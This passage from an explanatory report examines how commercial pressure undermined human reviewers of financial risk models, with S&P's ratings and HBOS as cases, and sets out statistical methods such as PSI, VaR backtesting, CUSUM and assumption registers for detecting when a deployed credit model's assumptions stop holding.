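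These studies are limited because none of them observed a reviewer. They show fairly well that estimates are lower where low estimates are profitable, and the models that produced those estimates had passed some kind of review. But a reviewer may have objected and been overruled, approved the model reluctantly, or not noticed a problem. Researchers would have to read internal emails to find out which happened.

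### S&P and the customers who paid for ratings

The US government read emails at Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the agencies that rated mortgage bonds and CDOs. In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. As part of the settlement, it accepted the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, a short account of how S&P had updated its models and reviewed its ratings.

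S&P's written rules did not keep commercial concerns out of its work on models. Its published code stated that an issuer's fee "must not be a factor" in the analysis, and in 2004 it separated its commercial staff more formally from its analysts. That same year, the head of its CDO group, who was directing an update of the model S&P used to rate CDOs, wanted the update to do little harm to one profitable line of business and to raise ratings by two or three notches in another, where S&P was short of market share. He and a colleague resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because they believed these would lose S&P business.

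S&P planned to release the new version of its model after 11 July 2005. It showed the version to investment banks, and one replied that S&P's existing ratings were the "best" available for certain weaker pools and that the new model would remove this advantage. By 20 July, the manager in charge of CDOs was reporting that the release had been "toned down and slowed down".

The second episode is closer to the problem of a model already in use. S&P had a surveillance group to check whether existing ratings still held. In November 2006, the group's head of mortgage bond surveillance sent executives a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated bonds. At a meeting on 7 February 2007, the group recommended a public warning on bonds from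 about 30 deals and closer internal monitoring of about 20 more. According to the agenda, further action would follow once the effect on S&P's business was "discussed and understood".

Five days later, a committee that included staff who rated new deals narrowed the public warning to 18 bonds across 11 deals. The head of surveillance wrote that she was "fine with where we are", and anyone who later relied on her email would have concluded that she agreed. But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were stopping her from downgrading bonds because they feared it would hurt the ratings business.

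S&P finally put 612 classes of subprime bonds on watch for possible downgrade on 10 July 2007. In the five months before that, it had kept rating new CDOs full of such bonds without allowing for the downgrades its own analysts expected.

The S&P case provides the most direct evidence that commercial pressure overrode reviewers, because it includes what people said about their reasons. That evidence comes from a settlement rather than a trial, and parts of it rest on one person's recollection. Stuart Delery, then the acting associate attorney general, said S&P had committed fraud. S&P's spokeswoman replied that the settlement contained no findings that the company had broken the law, according to The Washington Times (2015).

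The effect of such pressure also appears in the ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one of the big agencies and found that 84% of its adjustments to its model's results were upward. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing. Neither the CDO managers' experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the pattern.

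Deals with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades, although good judgement should have picked out the safer deals. Analysts may still have had good reasons for some adjustments, and Griffin and Tang could not see the reasons in each case. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests a commercial motive. The agencies were reviewing products for the customers who paid them, so the pressure was probably stronger than anything a bank's own validation team would face.

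### Experts who doubted the model and kept using it

The standard formula for CDOs was the Gaussian copula, which combines each borrower's chance of default with an assumed correlation to estimate the losses on a whole pool. For *A Device for Being Able to Book P&L* (2014), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed market participants, including the quantitative analysts (quants) who built and used these models. They found that many quants were highly critical of the formula, and some did not think it deserved to be called a model, but nearly all of them kept using it. This contradicts a popular story about the financial crisis, that bankers believed in the formula blindly.

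MacKenzie and Spears attribute this to how much else in a bank depended on the formula. Traders at different banks used it to communicate about prices, and risk departments used it to set limits. It also affected bonuses. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the expected profit to count in that year's results, and accountants accepted this more readily if the valuation model was one the rest of the market used. A quant with a better formula would have had to persuade the accountants, the risk department and the other banks to accept it, and his colleagues' pay would have been uncertain in the meantime.

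Unlike the reviewer who fears losing her $20,000, the quants could criticize the copula freely, because criticism alone changed nothing. An outsider who asked whether the bank's experts understood the model's limits would have heard a frank and well-informed answer.

Risk managers also disagree about what their job is. Anette Mikes, who studied risk departments at seven banks between 2001 and 2010, describes two cultures in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011). Some departments are enthusiastic about measurement and try to model more and more of the bank's risks. Others are sceptical of the numbers and focus on giving senior managers scenarios and expert opinion. In an earlier paper, Mikes asked whether chief risk officers were "compliance champions or business partners".

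Each role has a weakness. A risk manager who sticks to measurement can produce an excellent report that senior managers don't read. One who becomes a business partner is invited to the meetings where decisions are made, but has to be useful to the decision-makers to be invited back. Credit Suisse's credit risk department worried about damaging the bank's relationship with Archegos, a concern typical of a business partner. Mikes's work describes how these roles develop at particular banks but does not measure which of them leads to smaller losses.

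### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British mortgage lender, until the bank dismissed him in late 2004. In February 2009, after HBOS had nearly collapsed and Lloyds had taken it over, he sent a memorandum to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He wrote that he had warned the directors that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He believed that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for these warnings.

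HBOS and Crosby denied this. The bank attributed Moore's departure to a reorganisation. It asked the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG did not uphold his claims. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. He had brought a legal claim as a whistleblower, which HBOS settled in 2005 on terms that kept him from speaking publicly. By then Crosby had become a director of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator that supervised HBOS. He was its deputy chairman when he resigned in the week Moore's evidence came out.

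No court decided why Moore lost his job. His warnings were mainly about selling to retail customers, while the largest losses at HBOS came from loans to companies, so he did not predict the collapse. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the failure in 2013, found that the risk function he had worked in had low status compared with the lending divisions. It also found that the function's successive directors had little experience of risk management and knew that their future promotions lay elsewhere in the bank.

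A dismissal can also influence reviewers who hear about it. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example hears about a case like Moore's and decides blocking a model carries a 10% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $300,000. Her expected cost of blocking rises from $20,000 to $50,000. That is more than the $40,000 a failure would cost her on average, so she would now be better off approving even a model she was certain would fail. The story has the same effect on her decision whether or not it is accurate, and if the settlement is confidential, she has no way to check.

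### Do banks with stronger risk functions do better?

If weak standing is a cause, banks that give their risk staff more standing should suffer less. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of this standing for 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the industry's assets in 2007. The index covers whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is an executive and among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. It also covers whether the board's risk committee meets often and includes an independent director who has worked in finance.

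In the average year, 81% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. But the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people in only about 21% of cases, and in 69% of cases no independent member of the risk committee had any background in finance.

During the crisis, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits, and smaller falls in their share prices on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have smaller falls on the worst days of the next.

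A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the cause of the bank's caution. One of the study's own results suggests this. Banks that were hit hard in the Russian debt crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks in the years that followed. If banks chose their controls to suit their risks, a bad experience should have led to stronger ones. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not account for the whole link, but they wrote that both explanations probably matter and are very difficult to tell apart. The index is also rough, because banks disclose pay only for their top five people and the study had to assume a figure for everyone else.

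### Could it be something other than pressure?

Interest rates provide the best evidence that honest optimism doesn't fully explain why banks with little capital report lower risk estimates. Such optimism could explain both the low estimates and the greater risk these banks take. But Behn and colleagues found that the German banks charged more, not less, for the loans whose risk they were understating. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the interest rates those banks set, which suggests that their lending staff knew things that were not reflected in the model.

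Interest rates are imperfect evidence, because they also depend on competition and on what else the customer buys. The German study had to infer them, and could do so for only 11,759 of its observations. Saying that the bank "knew" is also an overstatement, because the loan officer who sets the price and the modeller who estimates the default rate may never meet. Still, if the price of a loan implies more risk than the model does, someone at the bank has information that the reviewer needs.

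Competition can also make a bank's honest estimates too low for the companies it lends to. Suppose three banks estimate a company's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank with the 1% estimate will offer the cheapest loan and win the business. If this happens with every customer, each bank's estimates can be right on average across all the companies it assesses but too low for those that become its borrowers. Behn and colleagues accept that this may explain part of their result. The higher interest rates are the main reason to doubt that it explains everything.

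Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain the low risk estimates, though it may explain part of them. Plosser and Santos argue that incompetent modellers would produce inaccurate estimates, not consistently low ones, but a model fitted to calm years will tend to underestimate risk. Still, the banks in their study were rating the same borrowers in the same quarter, so a shared calm period can't explain why banks short of capital produced lower estimates than the others. Lack of skill probably accounts for much of the size of the errors in 2008, and incentives for some of the differences between banks.

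A shortage of staff could produce the same bias without anyone giving way. Many of the German banks had more than 100 risk models each, with thousands of parameters. Suppose a set of models contains 100 mistakes, of which 50 overstate risk and 50 understate it. The business complains about the overstatements, which cost it money, and gets 40 of them corrected, but it has no reason to look for the understatements. Overstretched reviewers then catch one in five of the remaining mistakes, leaving 8 that overstate risk and 40 that understate it, even though everyone worked honestly. More reviewers would help here, but they would do little for a reviewer like the one at S&P, who had found the problem and could not get past the committee.

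The German supervisors had similar difficulties. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, which makes a consistent bias hard to prove, and they did not see the interest rates. Another possible explanation is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Behn and colleagues found their evidence consistent with either explanation. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found firmer signs of leniency after European authorities required banks to raise their capital ratios in 2011. Many banks did so partly through accounting adjustments. The extent of these adjustments varied greatly between countries, so national supervisors had probably tolerated them.

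Two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most, but both explain their findings by banks' motive to save capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks understated risk most for riskier borrowers, and reasoned that a riskier loan needs a bigger cut in the risk estimate to save the same capital. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safer borrowers, and reasoned that a small cut there saves more capital. Some of the conflict may arise because one study measured understatement in percentage points and the other in proportions. But if the same motive can explain either pattern, neither is much evidence for it. Comparisons within a single borrower are more convincing.

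### Reviewers who block too much

Bankers often make the opposite complaint, that reviewers hold up useful models and face no consequences for it. In the invented example, suppose blocking a model causes the reviewer only an awkward afternoon, which she would pay $200 to avoid, while the blame for a failure still costs her $40,000 on average. She will block any model with more than a 0.5% chance of failing. If the chance is 1%, the bank's expected loss from launching is $5 million but the delay costs it $10 million, so her caution leaves the bank $5 million worse off.

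There is evidence that banks do err on the side of caution. Between 2002 and 2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied had 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when correct models would have produced 0.63. Their VaR was much too high, which tied up capital unnecessarily, although the study does not establish whether reviewers contributed. In Germany, loans grew by about 8% more in portfolios that had moved to the new system than in those still waiting for approval, so slow approval meant that some companies borrowed less. Part of that extra lending was possible only because the approved models understated risk, so the delay did less harm than the 8% figure suggests.

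Nobody has measured how often reviewers block good models compared with how often they pass bad ones. Blocking a good model is a much harder mistake to see, because it only annoys some developers and leaves customers unaware of what they missed, while a bad model's failure leads to losses and an inquiry.

The same reviewer can make both mistakes. She asks for another round of tests on a small department's model because it has no powerful sponsor and blocking it costs her almost nothing, but she approves the trading desk's model with conditions because blocking it would cost her $20,000. At the end of the year, she can show an examiner a long list of models that she sent back for changes, but the list won't include the trading desk's model, which was the most dangerous.

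## Which tests can show that a model's assumptions no longer hold?

People give way to pressure more easily when the evidence is unclear, and evidence about a deployed model can stay unclear for more than a year after conditions change. How long it stays unclear depends partly on the tests a reviewer runs. In a hypothetical example, a consumer lender makes 700 one-year loans a month, using a scorecard that its developers fitted to loans from years of low unemployment. The scorecard forecasts that 2% of borrowers will default within 12 months, and the reviewer wants to know whether that forecast is still right.

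### Have the borrowers changed?

The quickest check is to compare the model's borrowers this month with the borrowers whose data the developers used to build it. Lenders usually do this with the population stability index (PSI). The reviewer sorts borrowers into bands by score, notes each band's share at development (e, for expected) and now (a, for actual), and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. Any change in a band's share, up or down, adds a positive amount, so rises and falls can't cancel out.

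| Score band | Forecast default rate | Share at development | Share in March | PSI term | Share in September | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 5.0% | 20% | 28% | 0.027 | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 2.5% | 20% | 22% | 0.002 | 37% | 0.105 |
| Third | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 32% | 0.056 |
| Fourth | 0.7% | 20% | 16% | 0.009 | 12% | 0.041 |
| Safest | 0.3% | 20% | 14% | 0.021 | 9% | 0.088 |
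| All borrowers | 2.0% | | Forecast 2.4% | **0.059** | Forecast 2.0% | **0.359** |

For the riskiest band in March, for example, the term is 0.08 × ln(0.28/0.20), or 0.027.

By convention, lenders take no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is higher. This lender would ignore the change in March, even though borrowers became riskier that month and forecast defaults rose by a fifth. It would consider a new scorecard in September, when borrowers bunched in the middle bands, which left the forecast almost unchanged.

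*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the cut-offs to an example in a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. They are the same however many borrowers the lender has. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of borrowers roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for the size of chance differences. For 700 borrowers in five bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.014 only one month in twenty. March's PSI of 0.059 is four times that, so the change is almost certainly real, even though it is too small for the cut-offs to flag.

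With few borrowers the rule makes the opposite mistake. In simulations with ten bands and only 50 borrowers, Potgieter and colleagues found that the PSI exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time when nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers, the rule almost never called for a rebuild after a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.10. This is weak evidence against the rule, which customarily calls only for investigation at that level. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the PSI also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two groups.

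Potgieter and colleagues propose that the lender first decide how far any band's share may move, and then test whether the data show a bigger move. If no band's share moves by more than 5 percentage points, the forecast default rate can't change by more than 5% of the sum of the bands' default rates. That sum is 10% for this lender, so the forecast can't change by more than half a percentage point. A manager can judge whether a change of that size matters, but few could judge whether a PSI of 0.10 does.

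If a scorecard uses 40 independent inputs and a reviewer tests each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Separate tests also miss changes in combinations of inputs. For example, a lender might get the usual number of applicants who are 22 and the usual number who have spent ten years in the same job, but some applicants are now in both groups.

Several tests compare all the inputs together. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) lists the main kinds. One trains a classifier to tell old records from recent ones, then tests it on an equal mix of old and recent records it has not seen. If the two groups are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. If it is right on 55% of 1,000 such records, the inputs have almost certainly changed. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, measures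 whether records are more similar to others from their own period than to records from the other period.

These tests check whether anything has changed, and with enough data they nearly always find that something has. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test of this type was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions* (2025) warns that such false alarms lead to needless retraining. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) emphasises that the result also depends on which periods the reviewer compares. December's borrowers, for example, will differ from June's every year because people borrow for Christmas.

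### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Suppose the main employer in the lender's town starts laying people off, and a group of borrowers from before the layoffs has applications identical to those of a group from after.

| | Application data | Defaults within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 700 borrowers | 14 |
| After the layoffs | The same 700 sets of answers | 21 |

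Any statistic that the reviewer calculates from the applications is the same in both rows. More generally, if the mix of applications has not changed, an alarm based on them is just as likely to go off after the layoffs as before. If it goes off in 5% of ordinary months, it will also go off in 5% of months with concept drift, which is no better than chance.

For the same reason, the scorecard's own confidence can't serve as a warning, since it too is calculated from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves this for alarms that combine a model's estimates of its own errors. In one test, such an alarm was very good at detecting corrupted batches of photographs, with an AUROC of 0.955. When the photographs stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, its AUROC was 0.500, which is no better than chance.

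Solozobov demonstrated the same thing with 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. Artificial changes to the borrowers' details raised the PSI of the inputs by as much as 1.84. When Solozobov altered only the record of who had defaulted, the monitoring measures did not change at all. None of them used the defaults, so this was inevitable, but the result is useful to show a manager whose dashboard shows no warnings.

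Layoffs may also bring in more applicants, or applicants with shorter job histories, and a test of inputs can detect that change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without outcomes, a lender can detect concept drift only if the inputs change too. Even then, the test measures the change in inputs, not how many more people will default.

### What recent methods assume instead

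Machine-learning researchers have put a lot of work into judging deployed models without recorded outcomes, which they call labels. Their methods go further than the PSI because they try to identify changes that harm the model's performance. This requires an assumption about how inputs relate to outcomes or to errors, and a reviewer has to decide whether that assumption is believable.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on disagreement between versions of a model. The training method produces many slightly different versions, all consistent with the original data. The test records how much these versions disagree with the main model on familiar cases, and raises an alarm if disagreement on new cases is unusually high. Versions that agree on familiar borrowers should disagree more on unfamiliar ones, because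 the original data doesn't show which prediction is right for them.

With batches of 50 cases, the disagreement method detected a harmful change 99% of the time for tissue images and 69% of the time for heart patients, both from different hospitals. A classifier trained to separate old and new cases did better on the heart patients, at 98%. But on a set of everyday photographs it detected only 4% of the changes, against 74% for the disagreement method. No single method was best on every dataset. The disagreement method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the rule connecting inputs to outcomes is the same in training and in use, or in the lender's terms, that there is no concept drift.

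*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), from J.P. Morgan's AI research arm, describes a test that uses a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. The test raises an alarm when the share of cases with high predicted error goes up. The researchers tried it on US census data, training models on one state's 2014 records and using them in other states and later years. It detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Its protection against false alarms depends on the second model not wrongly flagging more easy cases than it used to. Because the second model learned from past errors, it can't detect when a kind of borrower who used to be easy to predict becomes difficult.

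Another common approach reweights past loans with known outcomes to resemble current ones, then measures the model's performance on them. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used this approach to estimate the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When customers had really become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01. When a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

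The lender faces the same ambiguity if recorded incomes fall. Borrowers may be poorer, or a broken payroll feed may have recorded missing incomes as zeros. The two can look identical in the data, but the lender needs a new forecast in the first case and a repaired feed in the second. Leest and colleagues distinguish the two causes by monitoring the data pipeline, for instance by counting how many records failed to match. This is useful and takes fairly little work. But their method, too, assumes that the relationship between true incomes and defaults has not changed.

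### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Only outcomes can directly show that the default rate is wrong. The best-known outcomes test applies to value at risk (VaR). It yields a new result every trading day, but even a year of data is less conclusive than one might expect.

Under the Basel Committee's international rules for bank supervisors, *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank counts how many times in 250 trading days its loss exceeds its 99% value at risk (VaR).

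| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 98% | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 10.7% | 53.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 2.00 |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, which allows up to four exceptions in 250 days. This assumes that each day has an independent 2% chance of an exception. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are then 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%.

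A stricter limit would catch more bad models, but it would also penalise good ones. The green zone already excludes 10.8% of correct models. The Basel Committee concluded that no single limit keeps both mistakes rare, so it has an amber zone, where supervisors ask for more information before deciding. More data would help. With 1,000 days of data and a limit that rejects 5% of correct models, a model with 98% coverage would pass only about 15% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, which is too slow to have helped a bank whose VaR failed in 2007.

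The lender has a similar calculation to make. Suppose the true default rate has risen from 2% to 3%. The reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of loans she needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.03, n is about 1,400. In 1,400 loans she would expect 28 defaults at the old rate and 42 at the new one, so she could set her alarm at 37 defaults.

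This lender makes 1,400 loans in two months, but the last of them will not show its outcome for another 12.

| Default rate rises from 2% to | Loans needed | Months to make them | Months from the change to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5,200 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 2 | 14 |
| 4% | 390 | 0.6 | 12.6 |

After 14 months the lender has made 9,800 loans with the old formula, and about 98 more of those borrowers will default than the scorecard forecast. Making loans faster would hardly help, since 12 of the 14 months are spent waiting. Solozobov puts this wait at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, compared with one to six months for fraud.

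The table is also optimistic because it assumes that defaults are independent. Borrowers in the same town have good and bad years together, so one bad year can produce 37 defaults without any lasting change. The true chance of a false alarm is therefore above 5%.

Finding an error in one part of the portfolio takes even longer. If the default rate in the riskiest band rises by half, from 5% to 7.5%, the reviewer needs about 540 loans from that band to detect the change, which take almost four months to accumulate. If the rate in the safest band rises by half, from 0.3% to 0.45%, she needs about 9,500 loans, which take more than five and a half years to accumulate at 140 a month. German banks understated risk most among their safest loans, which is probably one reason the error could last.

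The reviewer also never sees outcomes for applicants the lender rejects. Suppose the lender turns down 300 applicants a month because the scorecard forecasts that 9% of them would default, but the true figure has fallen to 4%. None of them gets a loan, so outcomes analysis cannot reveal the mistake. Missing outcomes can also hide a rise in risk, as when stricter lending hid one among Fannie Mae's borrowers.

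One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the people the scorecard rejects. By the formula, it takes about 160 loans to tell a 9% default rate from a 4% one. If the scorecard is right, about 15 of those loans will default, and a manager with a loss target may not want to take those losses to get the information. Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid is cheaper, but it normally relies on the scorecard being tested.

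### Testing every month without constant false alarms

The calculation for 1,400 loans assumes that the reviewer tests once, but she doesn't know when conditions will change, so she has to keep testing. If she runs a new test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and after a few false alarms people ignore the alarms.

Sequential tests deal with this by carrying evidence forward from one loan to the next. The most common is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To watch for a rise in the default rate from 2% to 3%, the reviewer keeps a running score, subtracting 0.0247 for every loan that reaches 12 months and adding 1 for every default. If the score would drop below zero, she resets it to zero. In a normal month, she subtracts about 17 points for the 700 loans and adds 14 for the 14 defaults, so the score stays near zero. At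 a 3% default rate, she adds 21 points instead of 14, and the score climbs by about 4 a month until it reaches a threshold and she raises the alarm.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average number of loans to detect a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 months | 770 (1.1 months of lending) |
| 9 | 2.7 years | 1,300 (1.9 months) |
| 12 | 10 years | 1,900 (2.7 months) |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 12 makes false alarms about sixteen times rarer and detection about two and a half times slower. The change is worthwhile for this lender because it adds about seven weeks to a year's wait. For a fraud model that loses money every hour, a lower threshold might be better despite more false alarms. The choice depends on the costs of a false alarm and a month of bad lending, both of which the lender can work out before it starts the test.

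CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, however high the threshold. A newer family of tests limits the chance of ever raising one by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The reviewer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on how surprising each outcome will be. If nothing has changed, she can't expect to make money, and the chance that her $1 ever grows to $20 is at most one in twenty. So she can check the total as often as she likes and raise the alarm if it reaches $20.

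*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two tests side by side. One uses only inputs, and the other also uses outcomes and adjusts for mild changes in the inputs. If only the test with outcomes finds evidence of change, the inputs look the same but their relation to outcomes has changed, which points to concept drift. The paper's example is a hospital tool that predicts sepsis. An ordinary rise in the number of young patients should not set off the alarm, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should. A test of this type can still miss some changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a shift in inputs and outcomes together that gives such a test no evidence of change.

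All these tests still need outcomes. They make good use of each default once it arrives, but they can't make it arrive any sooner.

### What can the reviewer do before the defaults arrive?

A reviewer can look for faults using past data through out-of-time testing, which means fitting the model to one period and testing it on later ones whose outcomes are already known. The economists who studied the mortgage models did this after the crisis, but a lender can do it before launch. In *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?*, Whalen (2010) fitted models to data from five year-ends between 1997 and 2002 to predict which healthy small banks supervisors would later downgrade. He tested each model on up to six later periods. The models generally missed about a third of the downgrades and wrongly flagged about a third of the other banks. These results are mediocre, but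 they show a supervisor roughly how such a model performs on data that weren't used to fit it.

The useful result for the lender is how fast the error grows as the model ages. If a scorecard fitted to 2021 loans is accurate for 2022 but forecasts 25% too few defaults by 2024, the reviewer can estimate roughly how long the model stays reliable. But the test covers only changes that have already happened.

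A lender can get a warning on the day somebody applies by running a challenger model, a second model built differently, beside the one in use. The challenger might use only the last year of loans, or bank-account records instead of credit scores. If the main scorecard forecasts a 2% default rate for this month's borrowers and the challenger forecasts 2.8%, at least one of them is wrong. The reviewer can then look at where they differ most and perhaps find that the whole gap comes from people in one industry. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, because if the developers fitted both to the same good years, both will miss the same recession, as the rating agencies' models did with CDOs.

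A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backwards to what could cause it. Suppose the lender breaks even at a default rate of 5%. If the other four bands behave as forecast, it reaches that point when 20% of the riskiest band default instead of 5%. That could happen if half of the borrowers in that band lost their jobs and 35% of those defaulted, while the rest defaulted at the forecast 5%. The reviewer can look up what share of the band works for the same employer or in the same industry. If the share is 3%, she can move on to other risks, but if it is 45%, she has found a serious weakness before anyone misses a payment.

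The reviewer can also look for early signs of default, because borrowers who default often start by paying late. Suppose 1% of borrowers normally miss their very first payment, and this rises to 1.5%. She needs about 2,800 loans to detect the change. Those loans take four months to make, and their first payments take another month to come due, so she can detect the change in five months instead of 14. A more common sign requires fewer loans. If 4% of borrowers normally fall 30 days behind within the first three months and this rises to 6%, she needs only about 680 loans and can detect the change in about four months.

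Sanderink provides some evidence that partial outcomes help detect model failures. The evidence comes from a simulation on historical prices, using a model that ranks shares by their expected returns over the following weeks rather than a loan model. A CUSUM on returns partway through that period identified failures with an AUROC of 0.796 and raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower measure based on complete results. Alarms that used only the model's own scores had an AUROC of about 0.55. The study covers at most 100 companies, all connected with AI, and the ranking model failed the accuracy standard Sanderink had set for it, so the exact figures may not carry over elsewhere.

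Using late payments as an early sign of default assumes that late payers are as likely to default now as they were before. That assumption can also fail. People who lose their jobs with three months' pay in hand will make the first few payments and default later, so the first-payment figures won't show the problem. A lender that starts offering payment holidays will see late payments fall even if borrowers' finances haven't changed.

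### A register of assumptions

A reviewer could learn about the layoffs in the lender's town from the local newspaper, even though no calculation from the applications could reveal them. The proof that inputs can't show concept drift applies only to the model's inputs, so a reviewer can use other information if she knows what to look for. An assumption register, written before launch, lists what must be true for the model to work. For each assumption, it gives an observable indicator that would change if the assumption stopped being true, and the level of that indicator at which the reviewer will treat the assumption as broken.

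| Assumption | What to observe | How soon it shows | Level that counts as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers are like those at development | Share of borrowers in each score band | Within a month | Any band moves by more than 5 points |
| Having a job means a steady income | Layoff notices from the ten largest employers of the lender's borrowers | Within days | Notices cover employers of more than 3% of borrowers |
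| Borrowers have no large debts the lender can't see | Fresh credit reports on 200 recent borrowers | Within three months | More than 10% have taken another loan since applying |
| The income field means monthly income | Median income, and the share of blanks and zeros | Within a day | Median moves by more than 15% in a week |
| The lender uses the score only to accept or refuse | List of systems that read the score | Within a month | Any new system appears |
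| Borrowers default as often as forecast | Borrowers 30 days behind within three months, then defaults at 12 months | Four months, then 14 | 37 or more defaults in 1,400 loans |

The layoff entry would have helped most here. It might give a warning more than a year before the 12-month default data could reveal a problem. It is also the weakest evidence in the table about the size of the problem, because a layoff notice doesn't show how many people will find new work before their savings run out. A sensible response would be to rerun the scorecard's forecasts with higher default rates for those employers' staff and to track their early payments separately.

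Setting the level in advance matters because JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse all changed a measure while it was over its limit. Someone can still argue that 3% was too strict once the figure reaches 4%, but they have to argue against a limit that is already in writing. The levels in the table are guesses, and a real lender should test them on past data to see how often they would have raised false alarms.

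An entry is useful only if someone can say which figure would contradict it, so "the economy remains stable" is too vague. The list will never be complete, because developers can write down only the assumptions they know they are making. A reviewer can find a few more by asking what the good years had in common, or by adding an entry for each cause found in the reverse stress test. If she can't think of anything observable that would show an assumption is false before the losses do, the lender should at least know that it is relying on that assumption with no early warning.

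## What changes when the model is machine learning or a language model?

The developer of a ten-input scorecard chose each input for a reason, so she can write down most of the scorecard's assumptions. A machine-learning model may combine thousands of inputs in ways nobody chose, so some of its assumptions are patterns in the data that nobody has described.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a pattern in a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals measure most patients' kidney function in a routine morning blood test, but doctors order extra tests at other hours for patients they are watching closely. When the researchers shifted the times in the records and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the predictions got worse,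 which showed that the model relied partly on when and how the hospital ran its tests. Few developers would think to list the timing of blood tests in a register of assumptions, yet a new shift pattern could make the predictions worse without any change in the patients.

### Equally accurate models can disagree

Underspecification means that many different models can fit the training data and pass the accuracy test equally well, so the data and the test don't determine which one the developers get. Suppose that in good years, borrowers with long-held jobs also had savings. One model may rely on time in the job and another on savings, and both will forecast defaults equally well as long as the two go together. Once a town's main employer starts laying people off, the job-based model will still score a long-serving employee without savings as safe, while the savings-based model will not. The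 developers could not have told from the old data which kind of model they had.

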